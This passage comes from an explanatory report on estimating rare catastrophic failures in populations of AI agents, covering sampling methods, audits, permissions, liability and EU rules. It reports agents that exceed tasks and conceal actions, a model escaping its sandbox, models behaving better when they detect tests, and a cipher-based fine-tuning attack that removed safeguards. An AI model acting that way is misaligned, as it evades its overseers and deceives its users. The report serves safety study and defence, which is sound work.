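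The experiments are encouraging for failure types that developers already know about. The final tests used new passwords and grids, but the training tasks included the same kinds of optimised prompt and trap. The results give no evidence that the training would correct a forecast for a failure type it didn't include. Schwarzer and Niekum also looked at real conversations with chatbots and found that tails differed greatly depending on what they measured and how much data they used, so one correction is unlikely to work everywhere.

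### Rare outputs from a single prompt

Forecasts based on near misses need an elicitation probability for each query, and estimating a small probability by repeated sampling takes many attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have only a 5 percent chance of producing at least one.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares several ways around this problem. The researchers tested them on tiny models with one, two or four layers, whereas many current models have dozens. They drew random inputs and estimated how often the model's next word would be a chosen target. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

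The best methods used importance sampling, which draws cases from a different distribution where the rare event is common, then gives each case less weight to correct for the oversampling. The other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it into the tail. They did worse than importance sampling but better than simple sampling.

ARC thinks that studying a model's internal activity may be necessary when nobody can find an example of the failure. A secure hash function, for comparison, scrambles an input into a seemingly random string. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but anyone can easily estimate the string's probability by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only after a well-hidden trigger might pose a similar problem. ARC studied only single words and inputs whose words were chosen independently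 in its experiments, which were far simpler.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to whole answers from ordinary chat models. The method samples from a less safe version of the model and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the less safe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those 250. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. In the paper's tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

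The results also show that testing a single answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached 64 percent, so two models that look equally safe in a single-answer test can have quite different tails.

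Small changes in wording had large effects too. The researchers had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to bypass the safety training. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one prompt may therefore be hundreds of millions of times too low for another prompt with the same meaning.

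The researchers used estimates from 30 percent of these rewritten requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the rewritten requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could fall on both sides. Forecasting for entirely new requests is probably harder. The method also needs access to the model's weights, relies on an AI judge to recognise harm, and has so far covered only single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning. Agents that take hundreds of steps would be harder to forecast.

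Pernice and Aranguri (2026) also use a less safe version, but blend its predictions for each word with the original model's. They measure how often different blends comply with a harmful request, and find that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original. If a blend 40 percent of the way to the original complies 10 percent of the time, and a blend 60 percent of the way complies 1 percent of the time, extending the line gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000 for the original itself.

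On Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, Pernice and Aranguri's method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than simple sampling, and it also beat importance sampling. They tested whether each method could separate requests that the model never complied with in 100,000 attempts from those it complied with at least once. Sorting requests this way does not require accurate probabilities. They add that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere, and that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is common.

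*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* proposes a more general framework for generating rare outputs, estimating their probabilities and analysing the errors.

### Sampling agents instead of prompts

Pernice and Aranguri point out that forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues may mostly reflect how harmful the prompts in a dataset are, rather than the range of things one model might do in a given situation. Agents in a population also differ in their models, deployers, tools and permissions, so a precise estimate for one variant and one collection of prompts covers only a small part of that variation.

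Suppose a developer can run a million trials. If one variant passes all of them, its failure rate is below three in a million with 95 percent confidence, but the developer learns nothing directly about other variants. Giving 1,000 trials to each of 1,000 randomly chosen variants does describe the population, but less precisely than a million trials might suggest. A variant that always fails would be caught on its first trial, so the other 999 add nothing to the search for such variants. Even if every variant passes, the 95 percent confidence bound still allows up to 0.3 percent of the population to be variants that always fail. A variant that fails on average once in 10,000 trials would pass all 1,000 of its trials about 90 percent of the time.

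The best way to estimate the average hazard with a million trials is to test a million randomly chosen agents once each. If no agent acted in these tests, the result would limit the average to three in a million, whether every agent had a tiny hazard or a few in the population were certain to act. Finding out which agents are dangerous still requires repeated trials on the same agent.

A random sample requires a list of agents, and nobody has one. Han and Takahashi's audit of public variants, for example, had to use a hand-picked sample. A company that serves a model through its own website can see the instructions and tools its customers use, but not the copies other people run on their own computers or the variants they fine-tune and never publish.

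Some deployers would also refuse to take part. In a population of a million agents, if the deployers of one agent in 1,000 refused, a perfect record from all the others would put no limit on the hazard of the 1,000 left out. Deployers who refuse inspection may be the ones with the loosest settings, in which case the sample would miss the agents that matter most.

Even agents that researchers can test may behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes OpenAI's concern that newer models are increasingly good at spotting tests. They notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. Newer models may therefore recognize a test environment that earlier models took to be real.

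If a dangerous agent recognises a test with probability w and always behaves well when it does, the measured failure rate is 1 − w times the real one. An agent that recognises 80 percent of tests would have a measured rate one fifth of its real rate, which is a modest error compared with some of the others here. But an agent that recognises every test would have a measured rate of zero, and more tests of the same kind would not change that. The danger is greatest if the most reckless variants are also the best at recognising tests.

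Tests can also overstate how often agents ignore warnings. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in roughly similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, Infobae reports. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of the test runs and in 5 to 24 percent of the real ones.

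The models' beliefs about the test's purpose made a large difference. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought it measured whether they could resist malicious instructions, which gave them reason to distrust the warning. The study covered only six models, and the match between tests and real work was approximate, so it can't establish a general rule. It is still good evidence that researchers cannot correct for models' suspicion that they are being tested simply by assuming that every model does worse in real use.

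OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search its models for misbehaviour, which can uncover failures that ordinary tests miss. However, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes, the results depend on the searchers' access and resources, and do not show how often the failures occur in real use. A thorough search of one model may find more failures than a quick search of a worse one.

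### Incident totals without a denominator

Researchers can also count past incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

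These 44 cases cannot be turned into a rate, because METR did not collect them by watching a known number of runs. After finding more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, it picked 18 cases from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. A company that publishes more detail will contribute more cases, so these counts do not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

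The worst cases may also be missing. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report. It first gathered the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to the report, participating companies could redact private information or withdraw silently before approving any of it for publication.

A much larger total has the same problem. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. The total included incidents from both real use and internal tests, and in some of those tests staff were trying to make the models misbehave. It also included both successful and unsuccessful attempts to get round safeguards.

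A total of 30,000 incidents would mean a rate of 10 percent if there were 300,000 runs, 0.1 percent if there were 30 million, and 0.001 percent if there were three billion. Mills says that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, but test runs alone can't serve as the denominator, because some incidents happened outside tests. A rising total could mean that agents are becoming more reckless, that companies are running more of them, or that investigators are looking harder.

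By contrast, Anthropic reported a rate for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would require about 670,000 runs. But the model could not solve the tasks in those tests without escaping, so the rate would be a poor estimate for ordinary work.

The numerator also needs a definition. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as about 700 agents, or as the roughly 17,600 automated actions mentioned in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Counting it as one incident is sensible for estimating how often such attacks start, because the agents influenced each other. Treating the 700 agents as independent failures would greatly exaggerate how much evidence the attack provides about that rate.

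Incident records are more useful for finding kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are. A single well-documented case can show that a kind of failure exists, and developers can then add it to their test sets. This helps because gaps in the test sets make forecasts too low. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and give independent researchers access to the models and training data. Those researchers could search the training records for similar behaviour and calculate a rate, because they would know how many records they had searched.

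## What makes the tail thinner

Developers can make every agent a little less reckless, make agents more alike, run fewer of them, or find and remove the worst ones. The table compares one version of each measure in two earlier examples, each with a population of a million. In the first, recklessness follows a normal distribution, hazard rises as e^(3x), and the risk of a catastrophe is 63 percent before any measure is taken. In the second, fine-tuning has raised the recklessness of one variant in 1,000 by four standard deviations, so about 23 variants lie beyond the danger threshold of six standard deviations.

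| Measure | First population: total hazard left | First population: risk left | Second population: dangerous variants expected | Second population: chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63% | 23 | almost certain |
| Lower every score by half a standard deviation | 22% | 20% | 6.2 | 99.8% |
| Move every score a fifth of the way to the average | 20% | 18% | 0.23 | 21% |
| Halve the population | 50% | 39% | 11 | almost certain |
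| Remove 90% of those above three standard deviations | 55% | 42% | 2.3 | 90% |

In the first population, lowering every score by half a standard deviation cuts every hazard to 22 percent of its original value (a factor of e^(−1.5)). The average hazard is h × e^(4.5s²), where s is the standard deviation of the scores, so reducing s from 1 to 0.8 cuts the average to 20 percent of its original value (a factor of e^(−1.62)). Agents more than three standard deviations above the mean account for half the total hazard, so removing 90 percent of them leaves 55 percent of the total.

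Removing the worst agents appears to reduce the hazard least in the first population, but it affects only about 1,200 agents, while halving the population removes 500,000. A screen with a lower threshold would reduce the hazard much more. Removing 90 percent of the agents more than two standard deviations above the mean, or about 20,000 agents, would leave only 24 percent of the hazard.

In the second population, pulling scores towards the average works well only because it moves the centre of the reckless subgroup from 4 to 3.2. If developers made the variants within each group more alike but left the subgroup centred on 4, they would still expect 6.2 dangerous variants. A measure therefore has to change whatever made the subgroup reckless, and Han and Takahashi's patch and norms of deference might not do that.

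### How accurate a screen has to be

If a screen misses a share m of the 23 dangerous variants, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about

1 − e^(−23m).

A screen that catches 95 percent of dangerous variants still leaves a 68 percent chance that at least one gets through. To bring that chance down to 1 percent, the screen could miss no more than about one dangerous variant in 2,300. Developers could reach the same target without a screen by lowering every variant's recklessness by about 2.3 standard deviations.

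A screen's misses may well not be independent. If all the dangerous variants came from one bad dataset, the screen might catch either all of them or none. If it had a 5 percent chance of missing the whole group, the chance that any got through would be 5 percent instead of 68 percent, but if any did, all 23 would.

### Auditing fine-tuning jobs

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has the training data, the original model and the new variant, so it can inspect all three before anyone uses the variant. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this inspection to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the training data, question both models, test them on 330 harmful requests and write code. It then scored the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

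The auditor was tested on eight deliberate attacks and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models, with 20 audits of each. With all its tools, it detected the attack in 56.2 percent of audits of the attacks and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of audits of the harmless fine-tunes. Ordinary filters, which check training examples one at a time, could not detect these attacks.

Reading the training data was the most useful single tool. Used alone, it detected 23.1 percent of attacks, compared with 1.4 percent for questioning the models at the same false-alarm rate. Many of the variants misbehaved only under special conditions, which the data could reveal. For example, one attack taught a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The auditor worked out the cipher from the training examples, then used it to ask the model how to make a bomb. The hardest attack to detect trained a model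 on number sequences that showed no visible sign of harm but had been written by a misaligned model.

At these rates, a company that audited the second population would catch about 13 of its 23 dangerous variants and would almost certainly miss at least one. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless jobs, so only about one flagged job in 800 would be dangerous. If it ran ten independent audits of each job and rejected any job that raised an alarm, it would reach the 1 percent target but flag about 96,000 harmless jobs. In practice, even ten audits would probably miss the target, because an attack that fools one audit is likely to fool the next.

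Egler and colleagues also had another auditor review the results of ten basic audits, in which the auditor only read the data and questioned the models. This caught 49.4 percent of attacks with no false alarms, while a single basic audit caught 5.6 percent. A basic audit cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job. But even at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a single basic audit caught only 20.3 percent of attacks, and the full set of tools costs more. Reviewing thousands of false alarms and turning away innocent customers would probably cost more than the audits themselves.

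The false-alarm rate is very uncertain. It amounts to one alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five harmless jobs, and a true rate of 3 percent would give at most one alarm about a fifth of the time. Some of the false alarms were also partly right. After harmless fine-tuning on the popular Alpaca dataset, one model listed ways to destroy property when the auditor asked in a simple code, whereas the original model had decoded the same request and refused.

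The study's detection rate covers only deliberate attacks, so a company that worries about accidentally reckless variants as well as malicious customers can't use it to estimate how many of those variants an auditor would find. Sonnet 4 is also well behind current models. A newer auditor might catch more, though attackers can use newer models too.

### Limiting irreversible actions

Deployers can limit permissions without knowing which agents are reckless. Suppose each variant in the second population runs one agent, and deployers let only one agent in 100 take an irreversible action, such as wiring large sums or ordering biological materials. If they choose those agents without regard to recklessness, the expected number of dangerous agents with the permission falls from 23 to 0.23, and the chance that at least one dangerous agent has it falls to 20 percent.

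Combining this with a screen that catches 95 percent would lower the chance to about 1.1 percent, almost the same as with a single screen that misses one in 2,300. Two mediocre measures can therefore lower the chance about as much as one nearly perfect measure, as long as the variants the screen misses are no more likely than others to get the permission.

Some agents need to take irreversible actions to do their jobs. Their deployers can have a person approve each action, or delay it long enough for someone to cancel it. If reviewers stop 99 percent of catastrophic actions and each of the 23 dangerous agents tries once, there is a 20 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If each tries ten times, the chance is 90 percent. Approval therefore works much better if the deployer withdraws an agent's permission after its first blocked attempt.

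Approval is expensive when agents take many irreversible actions. If a million agents each propose one a day, and a review takes a minute, deployers need about 2,100 full-time reviewers. The reviewers may also lose concentration, because if one request in a million is dangerous, a person who checks 480 a day will see one about every eight years. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep baggage screeners alert. Deployers could similarly plant fake dangerous requests, and could also use them to measure how many the reviewers miss.

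Restrictions also have gaps, such as the internal system through which the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages. A deployer who counts only the permissions it meant to grant will underestimate what its agents can do.

### Liability and insurance

Liability gives deployers a reason to choose tighter settings. Suppose a firm saves $10,000 a year by letting an agent act without approval, but this adds one in a million to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost other people $100 billion. The added expected harm is $100,000 a year. A firm that was liable for all the damage and able to pay for it would keep requiring approval.

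But a firm with $10 million in assets can't lose more than $10 million. Its expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 a year, so it still gains by dropping the approvals. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance helps, because the insurer can pay more than the firm and passes the expected cost on in the premium. $1 billion of cover would add about $1,000 a year to the premium, which is still much less than the firm saves. The cover would have to exceed $10 billion to change the firm's decision.

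Premiums encourage caution only if insurers can tell careful deployers from careless ones, so insurers would need to see audits and permission settings. Insurers also rely on few customers claiming at the same time, but a shared flaw in a popular variant could produce thousands of claims in a day.

Even a few deployers who ignore liability can keep the total hazard high. In the earlier model, each standard deviation of looseness in a deployer's settings multiplies hazard by about 7.4. Suppose liability makes 90 percent of deployers tighten their settings by one standard deviation and has no effect on the other 10 percent. If the unaffected deployers are a random tenth, 22 percent of the total hazard remains. If they are the loosest tenth, 80 percent remains. The second case may be more realistic, since hobbyists, criminals and nearly bankrupt firms have the least to lose from a lawsuit.

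The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, imposes duties that regulators enforce. The rules for high-risk systems fall mainly on providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the duties can pass to deployers. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules until December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and until August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

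### Weights that anyone can download

Auditing works only if the auditor can see the fine-tuning job, but anyone can fine-tune downloaded weights in private. If companies removed every dangerous variant they hosted, but 10 percent of all variants were private and just as likely to be dangerous, an average of 2.3 dangerous variants would remain in the second population. The chance of at least one would be 90 percent. If only 1 percent were private, that chance would be 20 percent.

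People can't privately fine-tune the most capable closed models, but open models with similar capabilities follow soon after. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

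By this measure, screening hosted models delays private variants of the same ability by about three months. Defenders can use that time to fix software flaws or prepare for new kinds of attack. The delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter, because the measure uses scores for general ability.

Most people also lack the hardware to run the largest open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Mozilla put the gap at about 4.4 months, but it compared models running on hosted services. The weights of one leading open model, Kimi K3, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for it uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top model. A hobbyist's private variant is therefore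 likely to be more than three months behind, though a well-funded group can buy or rent the machines.

Checks at the point of action still work on private variants. A bank can hold every large transfer for a day, and a laboratory supplier can verify its customers before it ships dangerous materials, no matter whose model made the request. Private variants therefore strengthen the case for controlling access to dangerous actions, because that doesn't require finding every reckless agent.

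### European rules on modified models

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must, among other duties, document it. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

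If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. A modifier that passes the test for a model without systemic risk must document only its own changes and training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

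Few modifications come close to this threshold. Computing power is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so a modifier would need about a third as much data as the original developer used to reach it. Egler and colleagues cite an attack that removed a model's safeguards with only ten training examples. Such a change might still count as a significant change in systemic risk under the general test, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the one-third rule as the test and states that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold.

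According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, the original provider seems to remain responsible for smaller modifications unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. A company that hosts the fine-tuning can meet that responsibility by auditing the jobs, but a developer that has published its weights cannot see what other people do with them.

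The European Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how large modifications will change systemic risk, so the modifier should be responsible for them. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that the effects of small modifications can be hard to foresee too. But making every hobbyist a provider would burden thousands of people whose changes are harmless. A test based on what the modified model does would measure the danger better than one based on computing power, but someone would have to run it on each variant.

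The guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. These powers give large providers a strong reason to comply, but they do little against a private variant that the Commission doesn't know about.

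### Uniformity or diversity

Developers could remove most outliers by having everyone run the same variant with the same settings, but any flaw in it would then affect every agent. The table shows the trade-off for a population divided equally among variants, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw that makes all its agents act.

| Number of variants | Catastrophe that one agent can cause | Catastrophe that needs a fifth of all agents |
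|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 100 | 63% | effectively zero |

A little diversity can be worse than none. With five equally common variants, each accounts for a fifth of the agents, so one flawed variant is enough for either kind of catastrophe, and there are five chances of a flaw instead of one. Diversity starts to protect against the second kind only when every variant accounts for less than a fifth of the agents.

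The case for uniformity is strongest when one agent is enough to cause the catastrophe, and when deployers pool their testing and don't modify the variant they receive. But specialised variants are useful, and a developer that refused to offer them might drive customers to open-weight models, and no auditor could check what customers made with those.

Diversity is better when a catastrophe needs many agents, or when a flaw is likely to appear only after release. If a hospital runs all its agents on one variant and discovers a serious flaw, it must either switch everything off or keep using a model it knows is dangerous. With ten variants, it can switch off a tenth of its agents and carry on. People are more likely to switch a model off promptly if they can keep working without it.

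The right-hand column also assumes that variants have unrelated flaws, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. If half of the 1 percent chance came from a flaw shared by every variant, the risk in that column could not fall below 0.5 percent, however many variants there were. Buying from several companies may therefore provide less protection than it appears to.

Deployers can make different choices for different jobs. They could use one thoroughly tested variant for the few agents that can take irreversible actions, and have several unrelated models check those actions, with any one of them able to block. There would then be few chances for an outlier among the agents that can do the most damage, and any harmful action caused by a flaw in their variant would have to get past monitors that may not share the flaw. This would also cause more false alarms, because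 each extra monitor will sometimes block a harmless action.
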